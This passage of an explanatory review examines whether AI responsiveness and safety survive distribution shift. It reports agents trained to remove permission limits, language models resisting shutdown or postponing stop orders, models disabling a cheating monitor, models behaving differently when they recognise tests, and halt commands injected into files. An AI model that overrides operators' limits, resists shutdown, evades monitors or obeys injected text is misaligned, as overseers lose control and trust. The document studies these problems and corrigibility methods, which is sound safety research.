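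The result comes mostly from simple programs that store a separate value for every combination of situation and action, and each agent trained for only 1,000 games. With unlimited practice, an agent should learn to handle the noise it trains in, so the advantage of calm training should shrink. For developers with a limited budget, the finding is a reason to consider the order and amount of variation, but not much of a reason to leave it out. Here too, the measure was reward in the game, so the result is about competence.

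### Knowing that something has changed

If training cannot cover every change, a system might still be able to notice a new one and adjust. Zhao (2026) tested this in *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard*, using a simulated two-legged walker that had learned to walk from camera images. Zhao then made its torso three or five times heavier, which hardly changes the images but means the old movements no longer work.

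A detector identified the change almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is flawless. It also recognised weights that Zhao had not used to set it up. Using this knowledge to improve the walking was much harder. With the heavier torso, the walker scored about 26, and the best method, which added small learned corrections to its movements, raised that by 5 to 8 points. This gain was statistically reliable, but the walker still walked almost as badly as before. By comparison, it scored about 935 when Zhao altered the friction instead, a change it tolerated well.

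Other remedies did harm. Retraining the walker on the new weight lowered its score under the original conditions by between 20 and 50 points, and applying a single correction everywhere lowered it by about 410. An adjustment learned for weaker joints lowered the walker's score by 17 points on average in the condition it was meant for, though this could have been chance. Zhao reports gains of a similar size in a second simulated body, a running cheetah.

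The terminal agents seem to contradict this, because telling them about a change recovered most of what they had lost. The difference probably lies in what each system could already do. A language model that learns that one tool is blocked has usually seen many others in its training data, so it mostly needs to know what has changed. The walker had learned only one way to walk, so an alarm could not help it walk differently. The refinery's drones are more like the walker. If they have never flown by heat camera, a perfect smoke detector can trigger a fallback but can't help them finish the inspection.

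### An obstacle or a limit

In all the training results so far, a change in the environment is something for the system to overcome. People want that when a tool is broken or a file format is odd, but some changes are decisions that somebody made, and people may not want the system to overcome those.

Singh and colleagues' first example of a changed environment is a folder that has become read-only. They explain that an agent that had planned to save its work there could adapt by restoring write access and then finishing the task. They do not require this solution, but they count it as a success. The instructions that AGNI uses to design changes also list altered permissions and ownership as one useful type of change, in which the agent must "inspect and correct the constraint".

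Two of the published examples work this way. In one, an agent had to repair a program that installs software packages. AGNI had added a line to the settings that stopped the program from looking for packages in the public index, and the successful agent found and deleted it. In the other, an agent got the message "Operation not permitted" when it tried to start a server with the usual command, and the successful agent started the server another way.

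The restrictions in these tests served no purpose, so removing them did no harm, and the first agent's instructions asked for a working installer. But an administrator might add the same line to keep unreviewed software off a company's machines, or lock a folder because an auditor needs the files unchanged. The agent would see the same message. If training has taught it to treat such messages as faults, it will probably remove the administrator's limit as efficiently as it removed AGNI's.

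This is an inference from three features of the training method, and the study did not test it. AGNI keeps only tasks that have a solution, so an agent never meets an obstacle that should stop it. The change comes without an announcement or a hint, so an agent gets no practice in finding out whether a restriction has an owner and a purpose. The reward depends only on the finished work, so an agent that stops and reports a locked folder earns the same as one that does nothing.

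AGNI's tasks include no environment in which finishing is the wrong thing to do, so a system with the goal "finish the task whatever is in the way" never loses reward by pursuing it. Adding more tasks of the same kind, however varied, would not change that. This is the simplest case of the earlier arithmetic about rare training environments.

The effect might not be large. Only some of the altered tasks involve permissions, and practice with file formats has no obvious bearing on whether a model respects locks. AGNI discards an altered task if GPT-5.5 passes the check in a trial by breaking an explicit requirement, so at least the most tempting shortcuts should be rare. A model that has learned to investigate before it acts might also be more likely to find the auditor's note explaining why the folder is locked, and Claude Opus 4.7 took similar information into account in Anthropic's reruns.

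Whatever its training, an agent also cannot undo a limit without the necessary permissions, such as the right to unlock a locked folder. Singh and colleagues recommend running these agents with isolation and access controls, and say that their evaluation does not establish that the agents behave safely. Supporters of limits on use would say that such controls, like the drones' return rule, work because they are outside the learned software. But people have to set the permissions correctly, and the test environments that turned out to be connected to the internet show how that can fail.

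Singh and colleagues propose using honeypots, tempting targets that an agent is supposed to leave alone, to test whether agents respect the limits of their access. They leave this to later work and report no results. Their models would also allow a more direct test. A researcher could give the same task, with a locked folder, to the version trained on 8,000 ordinary tasks and the version trained on 4,000 altered ones. In half of the trials, the folder's owner would leave a note explaining that it must stay locked. If the second version unlocked the folder more often than the first despite the note, the inference would be right. The trials without a note would show whether either version had become so cautious that it gave up on ordinary faults.

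If the inference is right, developers could add tasks in which the correct response to a lock is to leave it alone and tell someone. This would resemble adding recalls to the drones' training flights, but it would be harder to score, because the agent must distinguish a fault from a lock someone set on purpose, and the two may look identical. Owners would also have to label their limits, since training cannot reveal a reason that appears nowhere in the environment.

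The drones would face the same difficulty. A developer who wants them to cope with smoke and fallen pipework will train them on blocked routes and reward them for finding another way to the tank. If an operator later bans flights over the first-aid post, the drones' software may treat the ban as just another blocked route to get around.

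## Whether obedience to instructions carries over to new settings

Research on responsiveness has concentrated on shutdown because it is easier to see whether a system obeyed an order to stop than whether it obeyed many other instructions. For example, if an operator bans a drone from flying over the first-aid post, the drone may stay away for reasons unrelated to the ban. The theory gives a reason to expect disobedience in new settings, but in the largest set of tests the models stopped most of the time.

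### Why many goals that fit the training would avoid shutdown

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider an agent that behaves perfectly in training. They use the term "training-compatible goal set" for all the reward functions that would make that behaviour the best choice. In CoinRun, the set contains both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level". States that the agent never visited had no effect on its training, so a function in the set still belongs there if the rewards of those states change.

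Suppose the agent now reaches a new state. One action shuts it down for good, and the others lead to more states that it never met in training. Some of these are recurrent, meaning that the agent can return to them again and again, as a drone can keep hovering at one spot. Krakovna and Kramar assume that no reward is negative and that the agent discounts each later step by a factor γ. The reward for being shut down, r_off, counts once. The reward for a recurrent state, r_i, counts V_i times, where V_i is the discounted number of visits. Shutdown can be the best choice only if

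r_off ≥ V_i · r_i for every recurrent state i

A drone that reaches a hovering spot on its third step and stays there has V = γ² + γ³ + … = γ²/(1 − γ), which is 8.1 when γ is 0.9. If V is above 1 for n such spots, the agent can prefer shutdown only if r_off is larger than the rewards for all n spots. Training has determined none of these n + 1 rewards. If each is equally likely to be the largest, the agent avoids shutdown with a probability of at least n/(n + 1), which is 90 per cent for nine spots. The argument applies only if the agent gives enough weight to future rewards. When γ is 0.5, the same spot has V = 0.5, which is below the threshold of 1.

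Under these assumptions, practicing recalls in clear air does not help, because being recalled in smoke is still a state the drone has never visited, and its reward is as undetermined as that of any other unvisited state.

The result depends on the assumption that training is equally likely to produce any goal in the set. Krakovna and Kramar list this among their simplifications, along with a finite number of states and a change so large that the agent can't return to any state from its training. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the equal-likelihood assumption is implausible. It implies that an agent that had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes would have learned nothing about whether to steal an unattended albino snake. Trained systems instead learn general features, such as what theft is, and apply them to cases they haven't seen. An agent that has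 learned to honour shutdown requests could likewise recognise a new one.

Suppose training has a 0.99 probability of producing a goal that carries obedience over to new states, and otherwise produces a random goal from the compatible set. With nine hovering spots, the guaranteed chance of avoiding shutdown then falls from 90 per cent to 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.9 per cent.

Thorstad convincingly criticises the use of the theorem as a forecast. His criticism does not establish that obedience carries over to new settings, because learned features can also generalise in the wrong direction, as happened in CoinRun. Thorstad accepts that current training may include too few shutdown requests and that including more would improve safety.

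He also argues, against a related theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, that these theorems describe what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it for anything. A dog that would like to keep what it has picked up may still drop it when told to. People also rarely call for a shutdown without a reason, so an agent that cares about the outcome should treat the request as information. But a drone responds in this way only if it has learned to treat requests as reasons, and it may have learned to do so only where the picture was clear.

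### Interrupting models at work

Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. After the researchers added an instruction to accept shutdown, the rate fell to zero for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Google DeepMind researchers later found that three leading models stopped resisting once the instructions explained how to comply. Much of the resistance may therefore have come from conflicting instructions, since the models also had orders to finish the problems.

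A model's behavior on a single puzzle is weak evidence about other settings. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) built a test that works with almost any task. They take a recording of an agent at work, cut it at some point, insert a request to stop and ask a model for its next reply. The model can stop, postpone stopping, refuse, or first ask for a check of the request's digital signature, which shows whether the trusted operator sent it.

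The recordings came from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent repairs faults in real software; Terminal-Bench 2, which consists of command-line tasks; and SWE-chat, which holds recordings of developers working with a coding assistant. Biyani and colleagues used 50 tasks or sessions from each source and interrupted each one at ten sampled positions. They wrote six requests: a plain order to stop, an emergency halt from a human overseer, a production failure, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task, and a warning that the budget was nearly spent. Testing seven models on every combination made 63,000 tests.

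A reply counted as non-compliant if the model postponed, refused or went on working. The overall rates were 0.8 per cent on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat, but they varied a lot between models:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
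| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

These measurements of responsiveness are reassuring about four of the models. Qwen, however, disobeyed about once in 110 requests on SWE-bench and about once in nine on Terminal-Bench, so testing a model in one setting is not enough to predict how often it will disobey in another.

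The wording of the request also affected how often models disobeyed. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen disobeyed 27.5 per cent of requests that mentioned a production failure and 2.3 per cent of those that cancelled the task. The timing of the request had opposite effects on different models. Qwen's disobedience rate on Terminal-Bench fell from 21.6 per cent near the start of a recording to 2.9 per cent near the end, largely because it called the request suspicious in fewer replies. DeepSeek's rate on SWE-bench rose from 1.6 to 6.1 per cent.

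Depending on the source, between 12 and 26 per cent of the non-compliant replies put the task first. Kimi took the budget warning as a reason to hurry, writing, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Such replies are consistent with the worry that agents trained to get round obstacles will treat a person's limit as another obstacle, but nobody has traced them to that kind of training.

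Some of the disobedience was probably a mistake about which command to use. Qwen failed to comply with 18.2 per cent of plain stop orders on SWE-chat, its worst result there. Nearly all the non-compliant replies to that order that Biyani and colleagues could classify came from Qwen, and in 46 per cent of them the model agreed to stop but then chose the command for postponing. The agent would still be running, but clearer commands could fix that fault.

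### Requests that a model cannot verify

In earlier runs, the models had no signature check and no way to identify the operator. Non-compliance on Terminal-Bench was 47.5 per cent for Qwen and 23.0 per cent for Fable 5, compared with 11.7 per cent and zero in the main tests.

These pairs of figures exaggerate the difference, because the scoring changed. In the main tests, a reply that neither stopped nor did any work, such as an empty or garbled one, did not count as non-compliant. In the earlier runs it did. A fairer comparison counts every reply that failed to register a stop, which the published results make possible:

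| Model | SWE-bench, with check | SWE-bench, without | Terminal-Bench, with check | Terminal-Bench, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 2.6% | 8.7% | 26.1% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12.4% | 16.0% | 28.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.7% | 11.0% | 5.9% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.8% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.9% | 3.7% | 6.1% | 23.0% |

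Verification still appears to help most models, but less than the headline figures suggest. DeepSeek did much worse with verification on Terminal-Bench, where a fifth of its replies contained neither a decision nor any work. The longer instructions may have confused it. The table also makes the main results less reassuring, since more than a quarter of DeepSeek's and Qwen's replies on Terminal-Bench did not register a stop.

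The check may not be the whole explanation. GPT-5.6-Sol asked for a check in only 6.9 per cent of the Terminal-Bench tests and still stopped almost every time. Each request in the main tests also stated that it was a signed order from the operator, which may have been enough to make the model stop.

Models sometimes disobeyed requests even after verifying the signature. On SWE-chat, they received confirmation that the request was genuine in 73.6 per cent of all tests, and 60.8 per cent of the non-compliant replies came after such confirmation. The figures imply that models disobeyed about 1.1 per cent of confirmed requests and about 2.0 per cent of the rest.

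A model can also stop too readily. Biyani and colleagues hid the overseer's emergency halt inside files and query results that a model would read during its work, 32 times for each model. Text in a data file has no authority over the agent, so the model should have carried on. Gemini stopped 26 times, Grok 15 and GPT-5.6-Sol 12. Kimi and DeepSeek each stopped 5 times, Fable 5 stopped once, and Qwen never stopped. Gemini, Grok and GPT-5.6-Sol were among the models most obedient to genuine requests, and they were therefore also the easiest for an outsider to stop.

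If the refinery's drones landed whenever a message contained the word "recall", they would score perfectly on a simple test of obedience, but anyone with a transmitter could ground the fleet during a fire. A test of responsiveness therefore has to include orders from people who are not responsible for the system. The hidden requests appeared only in runs without signatures, and it is not yet known how far a signature check would prevent such stops.

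### What the replayed recordings leave open

The models replied to a recorded history, and the test software blocked any task command they issued. A model that answered "stop" therefore did not have to shut down a running process or leave real work half finished. The tests also began when the request arrived, so an agent that had persuaded its operator never to send one would have scored as fully compliant. All the tasks were in software. The goals came from the instructions, so the results do not cover goals a model might have acquired in training.

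Nobody outside the companies that trained the models knows which of these settings resemble the training, and this is the main difficulty in studying distribution shift. Qwen's higher rate on Terminal-Bench could mean that its obedience weakens in unfamiliar conditions. It could also reflect the different reply format and scoring rules, which Biyani and colleagues warn make the three sources hard to compare. The developers could settle this by sorting the tasks by how closely they match the training data and comparing the rates.

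Obedience also differs between models from the same company. In a smaller test that used only the plain, unsigned stop order, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 failed to comply on 44 per cent of 50 SWE-bench tasks, while Claude Opus 5 complied on all of them. An operator who switches to another model from the same developer therefore has to test for obedience again.

### Learning while people interrupt

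Before language models, researchers asked whether interrupting a system during training would teach it to avoid interruptions. The answer depends partly on the learning algorithm. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) cites work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong (2016) and by Langlois and Everitt (2021) on systems that do not resist when people modify their actions.

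Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of how much reward follows from action a in state s. After each step they move the estimate towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), the value of the best next action

Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), the value of the next action actually taken

Suppose a drone can take a short route for a reward of 10 or a long one for a reward of 8. On half of the short flights, an operator sends the drone home, which reduces the reward to 2. If the learning algorithm Sarsa treats the operator's choice as the action taken, it values the short route at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 and learns to take the long one, where nobody interrupts. Q-learning, another learning algorithm, bases its estimates on the best available action, whatever the operator did, so it values the short route at 10 and continues to choose it.

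This protection works only if the interruption replaces the drone's action for a step. If the recall instead cuts the motors, the loss is a consequence of flying there, and Q-learning will learn to avoid it too. Hudson (2026) notes in *Corrigibility Transformation* that Orseau and Armstrong's approach also requires a description of the world that leaves out the agent itself and the shutdown signal. The calculation covers only what a system learns while people are interrupting it, so it doesn't guarantee how the system will later behave in smoke.

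An agent that never resists shutdown is easy to build if it doesn't have to be useful. In 2016 Jarryd Martin and colleagues described one that seeks its own shutdown as soon as it can. Building a system that works well until somebody stops it is harder, and two recent training methods are meant to do this.

### Making a system indifferent to when it stops

A system that gets more reward by running longer has a reason to avoid shutdown. Thornley proposes removing that reason by giving the agent preferences only between outcomes that last equally long. For example, a drone would prefer photographing five tanks to photographing three in a ten-minute flight, but would have no preference between a ten-minute flight and a twenty-minute one.

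Thornley and colleagues explain in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* how a reward can teach this. The agent does a series of short runs, and the reward for a run shrinks if earlier runs in the series had the same length. The agent cannot tell which run in the series it is in, so it can't plan to alternate. In an invented version with two runs, each earns 1, except that the second earns only ½ if it is as long as the first. If p is the probability of choosing the short length, the expected total is

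2 − ½ [p² + (1 − p)²]

This is 1.5 for an agent that always chooses the same length, and it reaches its maximum of 1.75 at p = ½. The best policy is therefore to choose the length at random and to do the task as well as possible whatever the length.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, apply this reward to agents in simple grid worlds and to language models. They score an agent on two measures, where l is the length of a run and P(l) is how often the agent chooses it:

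neutrality = −Σ P(l) · log₂ P(l)

usefulness = Σ P(l) × (reward earned in runs of length l / most that any agent could earn in that length)

When there are two possible lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness measures competence, while neutrality measures the absence of one motive for resisting.

According to the researchers' post about *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, the grid-world agents scored 11 or 18 per cent higher on usefulness than agents with an ordinary reward, depending on the learning algorithm. The language models also faced a kind of choice outside their training, in which they could give something up to influence when shutdown happened. This is the closest either training method has come to being tested for responsiveness in new conditions. The language models were Qwen3-8B, which Singh and colleagues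 also trained in their work on altered tasks, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Measure | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where influencing it was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

How well the training worked depends on how people run the model. If the software always takes the most likely choice, the training almost eliminated paying to influence shutdown. If it picks in proportion to the probabilities, as is common with language models, Qwen would still pay in three cases out of ten. The training carried over to one new kind of choice, but this does not show whether either model would obey an order. A model can be indifferent to when it stops and still ignore an instruction to stay out of the yard.

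Thorstad objects that the method makes systems less useful. In one of his examples, an agent has two steps to collect coins, or five if it presses a button. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects more. A neutral agent presses it only some of the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring, so there is no upper limit on the loss. The usefulness score doesn't measure this loss because it compares an agent only with others that ran for the same number of steps. The gains of 11 and 18 per cent therefore don't rebut his objection, and he acknowledges that Cullen and colleagues know the measure has this limit.

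Hudson raises a different problem. An agent that plans separately for each possible length plans for even a very unlikely length as if it were certain. A drone might prepare as carefully for the one flight in a million in which the recall fails as for the flights in which it works, and those preparations could hinder the operators.

### Rewarding a system as if it had refused

Hudson's own method aims to make systems accept shutdown or any other correction without making them work less well. The obvious approaches, punishing refusal or rewarding acceptance, can backfire. A system punished for refusing gains by preventing the order from arriving, while one rewarded for accepting gains by provoking orders that nobody would otherwise have given.

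The method starts by giving the system a free way to refuse. Spending effort on blocking the signal is then pointless, because refusing achieves the same thing at no cost. The developer next changes the reward. For each action, the system receives the value that the action would have had if it had refused any order, plus a small bonus δ if it accepts:

reward = Q(s, a with refusal) + δ if it accepts orders

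The system receives this at once and doesn't count later rewards, so it has no future income to protect. In an invented case, a drone can fly straight to a tank or first make a detour to switch off its receiver, and a recall may come on the way:

| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward under Hudson's method |
|---|---|---|
| Fly straight there, refusing a recall | 10 | 10 |
| Switch off the receiver first, refusing a recall | 8 | 8 |
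| Switch off the receiver first, accepting a recall | 8 | 8 + δ |
| Fly straight there, accepting a recall | 3 | 10 + δ |

The original goal favours refusing, while the new reward favours flying straight there and accepting. Hudson proves that, under stated conditions, the system performs as well as before until an order arrives, and that no other goal that leads it to accept corrections does better.

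Hudson tested the method in a grid world where an agent had to cross two squares, each with a 90 per cent chance of shutting it down. One square represented the official channel for orders and the other a fault. The agent could press a button to disable either. It was supposed to disable the fault, leave the official channel on and accept an order that came through it. Hudson trained each type of agent 64 times. When the official channel was on, agents trained with his method accepted shutdown in 89 per cent of runs in one environment and 92 per cent in the other, about as often as the signal came. The other types accepted it in less than 10 per cent of runs. When the official channel was off, his agents always reached the goal.

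The option to refuse freely matters because agents that had no way to refuse pressed the button that disabled the official channel in 62.5 per cent of runs in one environment and 79.7 per cent in the other.

The comparison probably overstates the advantage of Hudson's method. One type of agent received a reward of 128 for accepting shutdown and only 32 for reaching the goal, so a well-trained agent of that type should nearly always have accepted, but fewer than one in ten did. All the agents had begun with practice runs in which they only refused, and some apparently needed more training afterwards to change. In a second grid world, where accepting an order changed which fruit the agent picked, a large reward for accepting worked almost as well as Hudson's method, at 96.4 per cent compared with 97.7.

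The shutdown experiment does not show whether acceptance carries over to new settings, because its four test environments were the same four that Hudson used in training, one for each combination of the two squares being on or off.

Hudson also tested the idea on three language models, but only by describing the new goal in the prompt. The models had to write code that passed impossible tests, which they could do only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it detected a plan to cheat. When they knew how to disable the monitor, they did so in 73 per cent of cases. The new prompt reduced this to 1 per cent, though they still cheated about as often as before. The models could therefore follow a written instruction to accept shutdown, but because no training took place, the experiment cannot show whether a trained disposition would survive a change of setting.

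Even a perfect version of the method would leave some problems unsolved at the refinery. Hudson warns that a system may block its own corrections by accident, as when a drone takes the shortest route behind a row of steel tanks and loses its signal. The method gives the drone no reason to avoid that route, because it discourages blocking a signal only when the drone would have to give something up to do it. The drone also has to estimate what each action would be worth if it refused, and the smoke could make that estimate wrong. A first test would train the agents on three of the four grid worlds and check whether they accept shutdown in the fourth.

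## Whether a harmful change can be found in testing or noticed in use

A researcher can easily hold back one of Hudson's four grid worlds for a final test, knowing what each contains. Outside the laboratory, someone has to find out what has changed, either before deployment or while the system is running. All four views depend on this. A developer who varies the training has to choose what to vary, whoever writes an operating envelope has to know where the system has worked, and a supervisor has to notice that something is wrong. Even the case against delegating attacks rests partly on the claim that commanders cannot foresee what a weapon will do, and better testing could weaken that claim.

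### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the refinery's drones complete n test flights without a failure. If the true failure rate is p and the flights are independent, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers commonly rule out any p that would have produced the record less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest rate they cannot rule out satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

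p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 flights without a failure, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent. With one failure in n flights, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, so they would need about 4,700 flights in total to support the same claim.

The bound holds only for the conditions that the testers sampled, in the same proportions. If storms make up 1 per cent of 3,000 test flights, only 30 flights are in storms, so the bound for storms is 3/30, or about 10 per cent.

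A flight tests responsiveness only if somebody gives an order during it. If 2 per cent of the 3,000 flights included a recall, the testers have 60 trials, and the drones might still ignore up to 5 per cent of recalls.

Flights that share a cause of failure are not independent either. Twelve drones that fly on the same 250 days make 3,000 flights, but all twelve fly in the same weather each day. If the weather determines whether they fail, the testers have only 250 independent trials, and the bound is 1.2 per cent.

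### Counting road miles

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars' death rate was no higher, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Measuring the rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, with 96 deaths along the way, and would keep the same fleet running for about 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before cars go on sale.

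Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. That is almost the distance in the calculation, but the company still has too few miles to report fatal crashes separately. At least one crash involving a Waymo car has been fatal. In September 2025, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit them. This death counts because the benchmark of 1.09 includes every death, whoever caused it. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

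Waymo's miles also come from a narrower range of conditions than those in the national benchmark. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes that it hardly ever snows in the areas covered, and that the company's comparison with human drivers leaves out motorways. Waymo's city driving had not shown whether its cars could handle construction sites at high speed, and in May 2026 the company paused its motorway service in several cities to improve how they handle such sites.

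Testers can measure more common events much sooner. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study by American car insurers' research institute found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The study covered about 50 million miles, which implies some 64 Waymo crashes, enough for a fairly firm estimate. But Clubic adds that in Austin the cars crashed 4 per cent more often than people did. That difference may be chance, but nobody could have predicted it from the overall figure. These rates measure competence, not how reliably the cars obey an instruction to pull over.

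Evidence from outside the road test can reduce the distance. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, let an assessor state a prior confidence θ that the cars already meet an ambitious target rate, ε. The assessor wants to show that the rate is below a less demanding limit, p. To be cautious, the calculation puts the rest of the probability just above p, where clean miles are least able to rule it out. Each clean mile then multiplies the odds in the cars' favour by about e^(p − ε). Reaching 95 per cent confidence means odds of 19 to 1, so the number of clean miles needed is

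n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

If p is the human death rate and the target is a hundred times lower, an assessor who starts out 90 per cent confident that the target is met needs 69 million miles without a death, while one who starts out 10 per cent confident needs 476 million.

For the refinery, with p at 0.1 per cent, the same formula gives about 750 clean flights for the confident assessor and 5,200 for the doubtful one. The confident assessor needs a reason for that confidence, such as a simple safety controller that engineers have verified. In conditions that nobody anticipated, an assessor has little basis for starting at 90 per cent.

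### Simulators and deliberate searches

Testers can simulate 3,000 missions in smoke overnight without endangering anyone. This supplies test runs for conditions that rarely occur, but the resulting bound applies only to simulated smoke. If real smoke interferes with the heat camera in a way the programmers did not model, 3,000 clean runs will not reveal that fault. Testers can check the simulator by repeating a few of its flights in real smoke and comparing what the drones do.

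Testers can also search for failures directly, as AGNI does when it breaks one assumption of a working solution at a time. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews software that generates artificial images at the edge of the training data, including unfamiliar objects placed in ordinary scenes. Such searches find faults far faster than random sampling. However, because they pick hard cases, testers have to weight the failure rate in each case by how often that case occurs to estimate a drone's failure rate in use. If the drones fail in 20 per cent of smoky flights and 0.5 per cent of flights are smoky, smoke adds 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate. Testers can measure the 20 per cent, but they have to forecast fires to estimate the 0.5 per cent.

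A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. The 3/n rule does not apply because the cases are not a random sample, and a better search might have found something.

Tests are also less informative if the system can recognise them. Suppose a model identifies a share r of its tests as tests and always obeys in those, while in the others it behaves as it would in use. Only the unrecognised tests reveal anything about use, so a clean record gives the bound

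3 / [n(1 − r)]

If a model recognises 90 per cent of tests and behaves well in those because it is being tested, 3,000 clean tests support the claim that its rate of harmful behaviour is below 1 per cent, but not that it is below 0.1 per cent. If it recognises every test, they support no upper bound. Testers rarely know what share of tests a model recognises. They could look for remarks about testing in its written reasoning, but Anthropic had to withdraw conclusions it had drawn from such writing about its models' beliefs. Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is, as may have happened with the two newer Claude models in Anthropic's simulation.

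A system can behave differently in tests than in use even if it cannot recognise a test. If every recall test at the refinery is held over the same empty car park, the drones may learn to obey recall commands only over car parks. Testers can reduce this problem by basing tests on records of real use, as in the shutdown experiments on recorded coding sessions.

### Certifying a weapon instead of supervising it

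Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, wants testing to replace a person's control at the moment of use. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), she argues that such control is often an illusion. In 1994, two American fighters patrolling northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on a nearby surveillance aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but a different controller was talking to the fighters. An investigation found that 130 human errors contributed to the accident. Pilots in such situations have little time, incomplete information and strong biases, so human control does not guarantee good judgement.

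Cummings proposes "meaningful human certification" at two levels. Senior officials certify in advance that a target is legitimate and under what conditions forces may attack it. Engineers certify that the weapon identifies and engages such targets better than people would in similar circumstances, and that it adapts to events as the rules of engagement require. She thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets this standard for buildings and other fixed, well-mapped targets. It navigates without machine learning, by comparing the ground with stored maps. She considers software that learns to recognise objects far too unreliable for moving targets, because a small change, such as a bus lying on its side, can make it fail. She would also end the legal protection that American weapons makers have against claims for battlefield accidents.

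Ending that protection would help with tracing, since manufacturers would have a reason to find out what their weapons do and would be accountable for it. The research on takeovers also supports her doubts about split-second supervision. But one of her examples shows that advance approval can fail as well. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The bomb hit the location planners had chosen, but they had used faulty maps and their reviewers did not catch the mistake. Cummings replies that responsibility was at least clear in that case.

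A larger difficulty is that a certificate can cover only tested conditions. Cummings acknowledges that engineers do not know how to test learned systems for possible errors or predict their behaviour in unforeseen conditions. Certification therefore works best for the Tomahawk's fixed targets, where conditions change least. A weapon that targets accurately may still not obey a stop order, so a certificate should separately report how reliably the weapon breaks off an attack when told to.

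### How a detector scores unfamiliarity

If testing has missed a change, software might still flag it during use. An out-of-distribution detector scores how much each input differs from the training data and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Hodge and colleagues distinguish detectors built into the main software from separate ones wrapped around it. Built-in detectors need less computing power, but their performance depends on the software they are checking.

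The simplest built-in score uses the classifier's own confidence. A network that sorts photographs into "crack" and "no crack" produces a number z for each answer and turns these into probabilities:

P(answer i) = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

The detector raises an alarm if the network's highest probability is low. The network might give "crack" a probability of 98 per cent in a clear picture and 55 per cent in a smoky one. But networks can also give very high probabilities when shown kinds of things that were not in their training data. One comparison cited by Hodge and colleagues found that no scoring method was best on every set of images, though this simple one did best overall.

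Other detectors measure distance from the training data. If the average brightness of training pictures is 120 with a standard deviation of 10, a picture with a brightness of 150 is three standard deviations away. With many features, the usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where x lists the features of the new picture, μ is their average in training, and Σ records how much they vary and which vary together. Very bright pictures may be ordinary when they also have hard shadows, so the detector gives a high score to a bright picture without shadows.

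A third method trains a network to compress pictures and rebuild them. The network is good at rebuilding the kinds of picture it was trained on, so a large error suggests something new. For systems that act, a detector can predict the result of each action and compare it with what happens. If the detector predicts that a drone will stay at 20 metres and the drone rises to 24, the air has changed, even if the picture looks normal.

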